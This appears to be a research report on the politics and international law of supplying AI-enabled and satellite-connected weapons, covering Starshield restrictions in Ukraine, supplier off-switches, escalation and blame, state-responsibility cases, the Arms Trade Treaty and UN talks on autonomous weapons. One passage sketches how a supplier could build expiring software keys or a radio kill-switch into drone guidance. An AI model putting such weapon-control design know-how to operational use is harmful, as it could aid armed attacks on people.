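SpaceX next restricted Ukraine's use of Starshield, the military version of Starlink. On the night of 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones flying faster than 160 kilometres an hour lost their connection and drifted until they crashed, according to Mint's *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine*. Several operations failed. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that the speed limit dropped to between 60 and 80 kilometres an hour the next day and rose again a day later. SpaceX removed some restrictions in late October, but the 160-kilometre limit returned over Russian-occupied territory in early November.

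The drifting drones show why a sudden cut-off can itself be dangerous. If one had come down on a ship or across a border, the supplier's attempt at restraint would have caused an accident. A drone with last-mile autonomy might have continued towards a target, and nobody could have called it back.

*Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports that since the spring Ukraine had used satellite-connected drones to hit moving vehicles up to hundreds of kilometres behind the front. A speed limit makes these attacks harder, but it applies equally to interceptors, the drones that Ukraine uses to bring down Russian ones. A Ukrainian diplomat said that Ukraine could now intercept Russia's jet-powered drones only after they had entered Ukrainian-held territory (UNN, *Starshield restrictions in Ukraine continue*, 2026). Zelensky said on 12 November that some attacks had already got through (Euronews,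 *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says*, 2026).

Measurements from the October restrictions show a smaller effect than these statements suggest. Cybernews' *Here's how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine's defenses* (2026) reports the Institute for the Study of War's finding that Ukraine intercepted about 74 per cent of jet-powered drones between 14 and 24 October, down from 77 per cent. The share that got through rose from 23 to 26 per cent, an increase of about an eighth. A change this small over ten days could have other causes, such as different routes or weather.

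Accounts of who made the decision are inconsistent. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) says that SpaceX acted at the White House's request and without warning. SpaceX at first told Ukrainian officers that there was a technical error. Musk wrote in one post that he had ordered the restriction because Ukraine was breaking Starlink's terms of service by using it for attacks, but on 18 November he insisted that he had no control over Starshield. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the Pentagon sells and operates the service, but he also said, "We cannot direct a private company."

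### Companies as a third holder of control

This confusion would matter in a crisis between larger powers. Suppose Russia demanded that Washington stop a Ukrainian drone campaign, and Washington agreed. Washington couldn't reliably keep that promise if a company controlled the connection and the government couldn't direct it. If the company then cut the connection for its own reasons, Moscow might wrongly conclude that the White House had done so in response to its threats.

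A company may also learn late what its customers are doing. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review with an outside law firm and technical consultants, and said its terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Khaleej Times, 2025) reports that the company found preliminary support for The Guardian's account and disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services on 25 September. Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel.

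The process took 50 days, which is slow during a war, even if it is fast for a legal review. The unit had apparently moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the article, and sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Switching off one service therefore probably had little effect on the fighting. Microsoft enforced its terms against an allied state's military, but that military had other providers available, whereas Ukraine has no close substitute for Starlink.

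A company's reasons for refusing a customer may have nothing to do with escalation. Microsoft's reason was civilians' privacy, and another company might worry about bad publicity, sanctions or its sales in the adversary's country. Taiwanese officials have expressed concern about Musk's business interests in China, which include a large Tesla factory. Companies can also become targets. According to Reuters, Russia told the United Nations in September 2022 that commercial satellites used for military purposes "may become a legitimate target for retaliation".

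### Designs that nobody can take back

The Houthis would be much harder to restrain in this way. UN investigators reported in 2018 that the Houthis' Qasef-1 drone was nearly identical to Iran's Ababil-T, and that the group assembled it from parts sent from abroad. Iran can't take back drawings, tools or experience once fighters have them. It can stop sending money, engines and navigation units, but the group may have months of stock. With 200 finished drones and parts for another 100, it could launch 10 a week for 30 weeks without another delivery.

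Other suppliers can also replace Iran for some of these parts, since the engines and electronics are sold commercially. The Cipher Brief notes that the Islamic State used modified shop-bought drones in Iraq and Syria without a state supplying it with an air force. If a proxy builds its own weapons and attacks the wrong ship, its patron has an honest excuse but can do little to prevent the next attack.

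A military that builds a weapon at home may still rely on a part that someone abroad can switch off. Russia builds the Iranian Shahed drone in its own factories as the Geran-2. BBC News reports a widespread belief that a Geran-2 with a Starlink terminal carried out a deadly attack on a moving passenger train in January 2026. Iran could not have taken the drone's design back from Russia, but SpaceX was able to cut off the Starlink connection and did so within weeks.

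Open AI models and commercial chips run without contacting the company that made them. The company can forbid military use in a licence, but it has no connection to the product once it is in use, so it couldn't disable drones that contain it, even if a government asked.

A supplier that trains its own model can build in more control. It might design the guidance software to stop working unless it receives a new digital key every 30 days. This works for a drone with no radio link, because the crew can load the key on the ground. But if the renewal dates are spread evenly, weapons will keep working for an average of 15 days after the supplier stops issuing keys, and some for nearly a month. A hidden switch that the supplier could trigger by radio would act faster, but an enemy that discovered it could ground every drone in the recipient's army.

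### Control and blame

Tighter control makes the recipient easier to restrain, but it also makes the supplier look jointly responsible for each strike. In September 2024, when Western governments were considering whether to let Ukraine fire their long-range missiles into Russia, President Putin said that Ukraine couldn't use these weapons without Western satellite data, and that only NATO personnel could enter the flight instructions. He concluded that permission would mean that NATO countries were at war with Russia.

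Western governments rejected this conclusion, but the targeting data show they were closely involved. CIA officers in Ukraine helped their counterparts identify targets, according to a New York Times account summarised by Meduza (2025). Conversely, Russia reportedly gave Iran data without directing how Iran used them, which made it easier for Washington to treat the strikes as Iran's own. Whether control also makes a supplier legally responsible is a separate question.

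To see when tight control is worth the extra blame, suppose a recipient carries out 100 strikes. Some are on targets the supplier would have forbidden, such as a missile-warning radar.

| | Loose control | Tight control |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden strikes | 5 | 1 |
| Chance that the adversary blames the supplier for each | 20% | 50% |
| Ordinary strikes | 95 | 99 |
| Chance that the adversary blames the supplier for each | 2% | 10% |

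Let w be how many times more dangerous it is for the adversary to blame the supplier for a forbidden strike than for an ordinary one. The total danger is then:

loose control: 5 × 0.2 × w + 95 × 0.02 = w + 1.9

tight control: 1 × 0.5 × w + 99 × 0.1 = 0.5w + 9.9

Tight control is safer only if w is greater than 16, which seems plausible if the forbidden targets are nuclear forces, but not if they are bridges or fuel depots. Approving every strike is therefore a poor way to prevent escalation unless a few mistakes would be far worse than everything else.

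The supplier might do better by blocking only the most dangerous targets and leaving the rest to the recipient. If this prevented as many forbidden strikes as full approval but raised the blame for ordinary ones only from 2 to 3 per cent, the danger would be 0.5w + 2.97, and this arrangement would be safer than loose control whenever w is above about 2. The adversary might argue that a supplier able to block one target has permitted all the others, and the recipient may not accept a list of targets it can never hit.

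So far Russia has retaliated against Western involvement less than its argument implied it would. After the United States allowed Ukraine to fire ATACMS missiles into Russia in November 2024, Moscow fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Putin presented the strike as a response to the use of American and British missiles. He also claimed a right to attack military sites in the countries that had supplied the missiles, but Russia did not openly do so.

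### A defence that someone else can switch off

What looks to the supplier like a safeguard looks to the recipient like a weakness. Ukraine has had about one interruption of American data or connections a year since September 2022, if one includes the disputed Kherson outage. Suppose a defence planner puts the chance of a cut-off at 3 per cent in any month. The chance of at least one in a year is then:

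1 − 0.97¹² ≈ 0.31

The danger may be higher than a constant monthly rate suggests, because a supplier is most likely to withdraw its help during a political quarrel or a dangerous escalation, when the recipient may need it most.

Governments that have never lost Starlink service have drawn similar conclusions. A person familiar with the views of Italy's president, Sergio Mattarella, told Reuters that Italy needed assurances "that we can't be shut down". Taiwan is developing its own satellite network. Poland pays for several systems. Its foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, justified this by saying, "In wartime, you want redundancy." But alternatives are hard to find. In July 2025 Starlink had more than 7,900 satellites in orbit, while its nearest rival, OneWeb, had about 650.

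A recipient can also make its weapons less dependent on a connection. Armies already have a strong reason to put navigation and target recognition on the drone itself because of jamming, and the threat of a cut-off by the supplier gives them another. A supplier that often uses its off switch to gain some control over a current crisis may therefore encourage the recipient to build or buy weapons that nobody can call back, which would leave the supplier with much less control in the next crisis.

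A supplier has less control over weapons that the recipient produces itself. Washington can refuse to let Ukraine pass on American weapons, but it has much less say over a drone that Ukrainian engineers designed, even if they learned to build it while fighting with American help. Ukraine has signed or discussed arms-production agreements with 26 countries, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve. Since April 2026 it has also signed ten-year defence agreements with Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as part of a plan that includes Ukrainian weapon exports and joint production.

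## When does supply make a state legally responsible or a party to the war?

Lawyers ask separately whether the recipient's attack counts as the supplier's own act, whether the supplier is responsible for helping the recipient break the law, and whether the supplier has become a party to the war. *The International Law of Intelligence Sharing During Military Operations* (Milanovic, 2023) makes a similar division for shared intelligence, because the answers can differ. President Putin combined the three questions in 2024 when he argued that letting Ukraine fire Western missiles into Russia would put NATO countries at war with Russia.

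The sources for this section are a treaty, court judgments that predate AI-enabled weapons, and the arguments of legal scholars. No international court seems to have ruled on the supply of such weapons, so applying the rules to software is largely inference.

### When an attack counts as the supplier's own

The leading case concerns the Contras, rebels who fought Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government in the 1980s. Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, and argued that the United States was responsible for the Contras' murders and kidnappings as if American forces had committed them. The ICJ (1986) found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main Contra force. It also found that the United States had told the rebels where Sandinista troops were and had worked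 closely with them to plan some operations.

The court nevertheless ruled that the Contras, not the United States, were responsible for the crimes. To show otherwise, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the crimes happened. Even a decisive American role in supplying the Contras, selecting their targets and planning their operations was not enough without further evidence, because the Contras could have committed the crimes without American control. The court also noted that they reportedly kept fighting after Congress ended military aid in October 1984. It did, however, hold the United States responsible for the mining of Nicaraguan harbours, which people paid by the United States had carried out on the instructions of American agents.

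In 1999 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb convicted of war crimes. The judges had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on Yugoslavia's relationship with the Bosnian Serb army. They held that "overall control" was enough. A state has overall control if it equips or finances an armed group and also helps plan its military activity in general, even if it doesn't direct each operation.

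The ICJ rejected the overall control test for state responsibility in 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's case against Serbia over the massacre of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The court thought the test might be suitable for deciding whether a war is international, but said it stretched a state's responsibility too far. Serbia had given the Bosnian Serb forces considerable support, but the court found no proof that it had directed the killings. The court did find that Serbia had broken a separate duty to try to prevent genocide.

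These judgments suggest that a supplier's ability to switch off a weapon doesn't make every attack with it legally attributable to the supplier. In the Nicaragua case, the court distinguished the control Washington could have exerted by threatening to end its aid from the control it actually exercised. By the same reasoning, a supplier that renews a drone's software key every 30 days has potential control over the drone, but it doesn't direct each strike by issuing the key.

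### Helping someone else break the law

A supplier that doesn't control an attack may still be responsible for assisting it. The general rule is Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but the ICJ has held that Article 16 reflects customary law, which binds all states. A state breaks the rule if it helps another state commit an unlawful act, knows the circumstances of that act, and would itself have broken the law by doing the same thing. It is then responsible only for its help.

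Lawyers disagree about what the supplier must know or want. Under the Commission's commentary, the state must give its help in order to facilitate the unlawful act, which few suppliers would admit. Milanovic, in *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law*, argues for a broader reading, under which a state can also be responsible if it gives help knowing that this will facilitate the act, or if its officials deliberately avoid learning the truth.

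Knowledge can build up over time, as it did with the American attacks on suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean and Pacific. By mid-November 2025 the United States had carried out 20 strikes and killed 83 people. Britain had reportedly stopped sharing intelligence that might help locate such boats, and Colombia had also suspended its intelligence sharing. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* argues that the strikes were unlawful killings, which Washington denies, and that after 20 of them no partner could plausibly claim ignorance. It also argues that a US promise not to misuse the intelligence would probably not have protected a partner.

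A supplier of AI-enabled weapons may find it even harder to claim ignorance, because it often learns more about how its weapons are used than a rifle seller does. If drones send back video so that engineers can improve the recognition software, and the video shows attacks on ambulances, the supplier has evidence of a crime before it sends the next update. Software errors are harder to judge, because a supplier may know that its software sometimes mistakes buses for military trucks without knowing that the recipient's officers will fail to check. Knowledge may also be scattered among companies. Al Majalla's *Artificial intelligence is rewriting the rules of war and peace* points out that different companies may design the model, supply its data and fit it to the weapon.

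Article 16 applies only to helping another state, so it doesn't cover arming a group such as the Houthis, but other rules do. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ held that the United States had violated the ban on using force and the duty not to intervene in another state's affairs by arming and training the Contras. It also held that supplying weapons to rebels isn't an "armed attack", which a state must suffer before it may use force in self-defence.

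Whether arming a state at war is itself a use of force is more debated, according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security (2023). The answer makes little difference for aid to Ukraine, which is defending itself and may lawfully ask others to help. Russia has no valid claim to self-defence, so a state would violate the UN Charter if its help to Russia amounted to force. The legality of a drone shipment can therefore depend on who receives it.

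The Geneva Conventions also require states to "respect and to ensure respect" for their rules. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ applied this duty to a manual the CIA had given the Contras, which recommended "neutralizing" judges and officials and discussed when rebels might have to shoot civilians leaving a town. The court held that the United States had encouraged violations, even though the Contras' crimes were not legally attributable to it. The ICRC thinks the duty also obliges states to refuse weapons to a recipient they expect to commit violations, and to use their influence to stop violations that have begun. The United States disputes that it has such a duty toward forces it doesn't control.

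### What the Arms Trade Treaty requires

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, requires governments to consider misuse before they authorise an arms export. Article 6 bans a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo, such as the one on the Houthis. It also bans a transfer if the exporting government knows, when it authorises it, that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks on civilians.

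Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty covers exports that Article 6 does not ban. The exporting government must assess whether the arms would undermine peace and security, and whether someone could use them to commit a serious violation of humanitarian or human rights law. It must also consider ways to reduce these risks. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that the government must refuse the export if an "overriding" risk remains, but the treaty doesn't define "overriding".

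The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) had 118 parties in August 2026, including China, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026). The United States signed it but announced in 2019 that it would not join. Israel, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates have signed but not ratified it, and Russia and Iran have not signed. Solmirano (2026), in *Status of Participation*, counts 33 of the 50 largest exporters as parties, but those 33 account for less than half of the arms trade.

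The Arms Trade Treaty covers eight categories of weapon, from battle tanks to small arms, along with their munitions and the parts needed to assemble them, according to NTI's *Arms Trade Treaty (ATT)*. Missiles and combat aircraft are on the list, so many attack drones probably count. But the list doesn't mention software or data, so a recognition program sent over the internet, or a stream of coordinates, may fall outside it. The parties were still discussing the treaty's scope in August.

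### When a supplier joins the war

When a supplier becomes a party to a war, its soldiers become lawful targets under the laws of war, and it takes on duties such as caring for the wounded. But becoming a party doesn't entitle the enemy to attack the supplier, as *Identifying co-parties to armed conflict in international law* (Wentker, Jackson and Hill-Cawthorne, 2024) explains. The UN Charter's ban on force still applies between the parties, and an aggressor has no right of self-defence against a state that lawfully helps its victim.

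No treaty sets out when a supplier becomes a party to a war. Wentker and colleagues propose that a supplier must meet two conditions. Its acts must be directly connected to hostilities, meaning the acts that harm the enemy, and it must cooperate or coordinate with the recipient in those hostilities. It must know the relevant facts but doesn't have to want to join the war. The enemy's opinion does not settle whether the supplier is a party. Orakhelashvili, in *Legal arguments and political cost*, questions the legal grounds for these criteria. Wentker and colleagues acknowledge that neither treaties nor customary law spell them out, and derive them from the wider legal framework and state practice.

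There is broad agreement that selling weapons does not by itself make a state a party to a war. Wentker and colleagues reason that a weapon harms the enemy only when someone uses it, and the legal scholar Julia Grignon concludes in IRSEM's *Co-belligerency* that arming Ukraine doesn't make states parties. Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, two American law professors, took a broader view in 2005, arguing that a neutral state can become a party if it systematically or significantly violates its duties of neutrality, which traditionally forbid supplying arms. Wentker and colleagues reply that neutrality law exists to contain wars, so using violations of it to extend a war would defeat its purpose. They add that Germany and Italy let the American-led coalition use their territory during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and other states did not treat them as parties.

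Whether sharing intelligence makes a state a party to a war is more controversial. The British lawyer Christopher Greenwood, later an ICJ judge, wrote in 2008 that support makes a state a party if it is closely related in space and time to measures that harm the enemy, but he excluded intelligence. Michael Schmitt of the US military academy at West Point accepts the need for a close link but not the exclusion. In the Lieber Institute's *Are We at War?* (2022), he argues that passing on the precise location of a target can make a state a party if the state intends to help with a particular attack, but that sharing general information about troop movements would not.

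To decide whether support makes a state a party to a war, the ICRC looks for a direct effect on the enemy's ability to fight. Its legal adviser Tristan Ferraro counts intelligence that the recipient uses immediately in combat. The ICRC developed this approach for civil wars, but has suggested that similar reasoning could apply to wars between states. Wentker and colleagues also think that locating and verifying a specific target can be enough to make a state a party. They treat real-time delivery as useful evidence, but neither necessary nor sufficient. Russia went further in 2022, claiming that the United States was taking part directly because it "essentially coordinates and develops military operations" for Ukraine.

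Whether a supplier becomes a party to the war can depend on the difference between intending an attack and knowing about it. The United States reportedly confirmed the identity and position of the Russian cruiser *Moskva* before Ukraine sank it, but American officials said they hadn't known an attack was coming. If that is true, the United States did not become a party by Schmitt's test. Wentker and colleagues would also hesitate to call it one, because they require the supplier to know how the recipient uses its help.

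### One drone in four versions

Suppose a supplier sells 100 drones with target-recognition software to an allied state that is fighting a neighbour. In the second month the recipient's commanders start deliberately attacking ambulances, and the supplier finds out a few days later. The table shows how the probable answers change with the form of supply.

| What the supplier provides | Are the attacks legally its own? | Is it responsible for assisting them? | Is it a party to the war? |
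|---|---|---|---|
| Drones, sold once | No | Only if it knew of the danger when it delivered them | No, on almost every view |
| Drones and regular software updates | No | Possibly, if it sends updates after finding out | Probably not, unless an update serves a specific operation |
| Drones and live target feeds | Probably not | Probably, if the feed continues to help with the attacks | Disputed: Greenwood says no; Schmitt, the ICRC and Wentker and colleagues say it can be |
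| Drones and staff who operate the software | Yes for attacks its own officials carry out | Possibly, for other attacks they help with | Yes, on most views, if they are state personnel taking part in combat |

When a state makes a single sale, its responsibility depends on what it knew at delivery. If the recipient had already attacked ambulances with other weapons, the supplier should have expected similar attacks. The Arms Trade Treaty is most useful in such cases because it requires a government to assess these risks before it authorises the export.

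Each update is a new act of assistance, so the supplier can't rely on what it knew when it first supplied the system. Most updates resemble training, which improves a recipient's general abilities and doesn't make the trainer a party to the war. But if engineers update the software to recognise one type of air-defence radar the night before a planned raid on such a radar, their work begins to look like joint planning of a specific operation, which Wentker and colleagues think could make the supplier a party.

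A live automated feed is the hardest case because it is both routine intelligence under a standing agreement and information about specific military targets, which Wentker and colleagues treat as separate categories. American forces based in Japan and South Korea already use real-time data-sharing systems with their hosts, according to Lawfare. In a war, software on the supplier's computers might find a vehicle in a satellite image and send its coordinates to a drone without any official seeing them. Under Schmitt's test, the supplier could argue that nobody intended to help with that particular attack. The enemy could reply that the supplier, by switching on the feed, intended to help with every attack that used it.

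A feed also makes it less clear who must check the target. The laws of war require those who decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Opinio Juris' *Intelligence Sharing and Ukraine* (2022) asks what this means for a recipient that relies entirely on a partner's information. The supplier and the recipient may each assume that the other checks the image before an attack.

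A supplier that stops providing targeting intelligence could cease to be a party to the war, though not immediately. Wentker and colleagues think its status ends once it has returned to general surveillance and the change is stable. Without the stability condition, a supplier could join and leave the war several times a week.

If the supplier's soldiers operate the software, their acts normally count as the supplier's own. The exception is when a state puts its personnel fully under another state's authority, which the supplier might claim to have done. The acts of a private company's engineers count as the supplier state's only if that state directs or controls them or has given them official powers. The engineers can still lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, though lawyers may disagree about whether updating a drone's software from an office counts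 as taking a direct part.

The answers also change if the recipient is an armed group rather than an allied state. Wentker and colleagues argue that a supplier state can't join an armed group as a party to its war against another state. The group's war remains a separate, non-international conflict unless the supplier controls the group so fully that its acts become the supplier's own. The supplier would enter a war with the enemy state only if the two states resorted to armed force against each other, and Wentker and colleagues doubt that providing targeting intelligence alone would meet that condition. The same intelligence could therefore make a supplier a party if it went to an allied army, but not if it went to a proxy.

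### Retaliation doesn't follow the law

An enemy under attack may not care about these distinctions. European governments that arm Ukraine are helping a state defend itself and, on the prevailing view, are not parties to the war. Russia has still published a list of European drone factories and called them potential targets. *Moving red lines*, an article about legal arguments in that war, interprets such claims more as warnings about what the other side should not do than as attempts to state the law correctly. A government that dismisses a claim as legally wrong could therefore miss the threat in it.

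Several Gulf states host American bases. Opinio Juris' *Gulf States and Iran* (2026) considers whether those states could be responsible under Article 16 if American forces used the bases to support the 2026 war with Iran without launching attacks from them. An article in Iran Daily, an Iranian newspaper, acknowledges that the law hasn't settled whether hosting attacks launched from the bases would make the Gulf states parties to the war. Despite this uncertainty, Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at them within four weeks, and the United Arab Emirates suffered the most, according to Cook, in *The Gulf Didn't Want the Iran War*.

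Suppliers that may have crossed a legal line have sometimes faced much milder responses. The Middle East Institute's *Russia's Wartime Support for Iran* reports that Dan Caine, the top American general, confirmed that Russia had aided Iran. If Russia knowingly gave Iran the positions of American warships for specific attacks, Schmitt's argument would make it a party to the war. ISW's *Iran Update* (2026) reports that American officials feared Russian or Chinese targeting help had enabled later attacks on American vessels. But the United States had answered China's supply of satellite images in May with sanctions on several Chinese entities rather than force.

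Kuwait's support for Iraq during the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s helped draw the United States into battle with Iran, even though most governments didn't regard Kuwait as a party to the war. Kuwait gave Iraq financial and logistical support and reportedly let Iraqi combat aircraft use its airspace. Iran considered Kuwait a party and attacked ships trading with it. In 1987 the United States put Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag and began escorting them. In April 1988, after an Iranian mine badly damaged an American frigate, the US Navy destroyed two Iranian oil platforms and sank several Iranian vessels in a single day.

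## What have states already agreed, and does it cover supply to others?

Legal status gives a supplier little protection from retaliation, so governments have good reason to agree in advance on what they will supply and to whom. Most of the evidence below comes from adopted texts, drafts and voting records, which show what governments promised to do but not whether they did it. Accounts of the closed talks come from diplomats and campaigners who wanted a particular result, and the UN transcripts were generated automatically and are not official records.

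### The weapons convention

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, Israel, Turkey and Ukraine, but not Iran. The detailed rules are in separate protocols, which bind only the states that accept them. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

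Two sets of rules under the convention already restrict supply. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids parties to transfer these weapons to anyone. The 1996 rules on mines forbid parties to transfer mines to any recipient other than a state or an authorised state agency, so parties cannot supply them to a non-state proxy. Diplomats could cite both as precedents for a similar rule on autonomous weapons.

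States do not have such a rule yet. A group of government experts spent 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on "elements of an instrument", the building blocks of a possible agreement, and adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026. The elements are not a treaty and do not bind any state. They describe what an autonomous weapon is, confirm that the laws of war apply to it, call for human judgement and control, and list measures on testing and accountability. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised them in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

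The description determines which supplied weapons a later agreement might cover. On the last day, In den Bosch recorded that the test is what a system can do, not what it was designed for, according to a UN transcript. He also distinguished between a particular formation that officers have selected and a category of targets from which the system chooses. On this reading, the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia would count as autonomous, because its software looked for listed kinds of object. A drone that can only follow a vehicle its pilot has marked probably wouldn't. Most AI-enabled drones supplied today are of that second type, and the description doesn't cover decision-support systems either.

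### The clause on transfer

The expert group's earlier working draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, December 2025), did cover supply. Under one clause, states "shall refrain from" making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with the laws of war. States could still keep or transfer a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures.

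The elements that the group adopted very likely contain no rule on transfer. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records In den Bosch announcing on 3 September, the day before the group adopted its report, that he had removed "the former para 34". He explained that some delegations objected to the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He didn't describe the paragraph's content, but Austria's delegate said that it had covered "manufacturing and other issues", and Armenia's regretted that the new text left out the transfer and possible diversion of such systems. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also lists paragraph 34 as the last of four prohibitions, and the transfer clause had been the fourth in the December draft.

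Losing the clause matters less than it might seem, because it would have covered only weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and most autonomous weapons have some lawful use. For example, a drone might reliably recognise tanks in open desert but confuse buses with military trucks in a town. Because a recipient could use it lawfully in the desert, the clause would not have stopped a supplier from selling it to an army that was fighting in towns. The Arms Trade Treaty is stricter in this respect, because it requires an exporting government to consider what the particular recipient is likely to do.

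Other parts of the December draft could affect supply indirectly. Under these, states should review the legality of autonomous weapons they acquire, and do so again after any change that significantly affects how the weapons identify, select or attack targets. A recipient would have to review a drone on delivery and after each major software update. States must also prevent and suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction, which might include a company's engineers. The adopted wording may be weaker, because In den Bosch amended several of these passages in September.

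Before the adoption, Turkey, a major exporter of drones, stated for the record that the elements create no new legal obligations and should not be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. If suppliers follow that interpretation, a recipient may have to review a weapon's legality without seeing how its software works.

### Two more years of talks

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November to decide what to do with the draft elements. Campaigners wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol within one year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements, including 66 parties to the convention. By the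 end of the conference, it counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty.

Russia was the firmest opponent. Its delegate said in September that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and that each state should decide for itself how people control these weapons. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026) relays what diplomats told The Guardian, that the Russian delegation deliberately dragged out the talks while the American one looked for a statement everyone could accept. But the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey didn't want a binding treaty either. In September, American and Russian delegates also spent about 15 hours amending the draft elements and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

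Some suppliers and recipients took similar positions. China, Iran and Ukraine all supported a new protocol or said they were willing to, although Iran would not be bound by one unless it joined. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish a treaty within a year.

The parties compromised on a mandate for the experts to keep working through 2027 and 2028. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts are to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be legally binding. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could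 see the glass as half full or half empty. The published accounts of the mandate don't mention supply, but the experts could still bring the transfer clause back.

The Red Cross regretted that the conference hadn't started negotiations. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that people's presence can trigger, partly because armed groups may acquire or modify them. It would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon detects it. The wording it proposed for the ban in August covers developing and using such weapons, but not transferring them. It also asked states to keep the draft's existing prohibitions, including paragraph 34.

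### Votes in the General Assembly

In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Anews. Only about 95 supported a treaty in Geneva a month later. A state can vote for "an instrument" without accepting that it should be binding, and the committee includes states outside the weapons convention. The committee's vote also can't override an objection in Geneva, even from a single state.

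The Assembly had adopted a similar resolution in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). This resolution comes closest to addressing supply. When the First Committee approved it that November, states expressed concern about escalation and about the spread of these weapons "to unauthorized recipients and non-State actors" (quoted in Salisbury CND, *UNGA passes resolution on use of Autonomous Weapons*, 2025). But expressing concern imposes no duty, and it is arguable whether "unauthorized" covers a proxy when the state arming it has authorised the delivery.

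The Assembly voted on two other AI resolutions on the same day, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. It voted 167 to 5 to arrange informal talks in Geneva on military AI, and 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia voted against both resolutions, and Britain and France also opposed the nuclear one. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so they don't legally bind even the states that voted for them.

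### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Governments that endorse it promise to review the legality of their systems, test them for clearly defined uses, train their operators, and have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications. They also promise to keep the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, Israel, Turkey and Ukraine. China, Russia and Iran had not.

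The declaration isn't binding and has no clause on exports. A government could therefore follow its wording while selling an ally a drone that it had tested thoroughly for its own army but never on the ally's terrain or vehicles. The promise about deactivation also doesn't specify who should be able to switch off a weapon after a sale.

The United States doesn't appear to have withdrawn its endorsement, but it has done less to support such agreements since 2025. Besides its votes in the General Assembly, it declined to sign the latest text from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague. In Seoul in 2024, 61 endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February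 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed a list of 20 principles, according to Reuters. The signatories included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. Russia has endorsed none of the three texts.

The A Coruña principles that Reuters described concern how a military uses its own systems, including its chain of command, testing and training. The Seoul blueprint goes slightly further on supply. It refers generally to security measures that keep irresponsible actors from acquiring harmful military AI, but it doesn't define who is irresponsible, and a patron is unlikely to apply that label to its own proxy.

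### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, without a treaty or inspections. It covers only that decision, so an ally could use AI-enabled drones to destroy mobile nuclear launchers without anyone breaking the promise.

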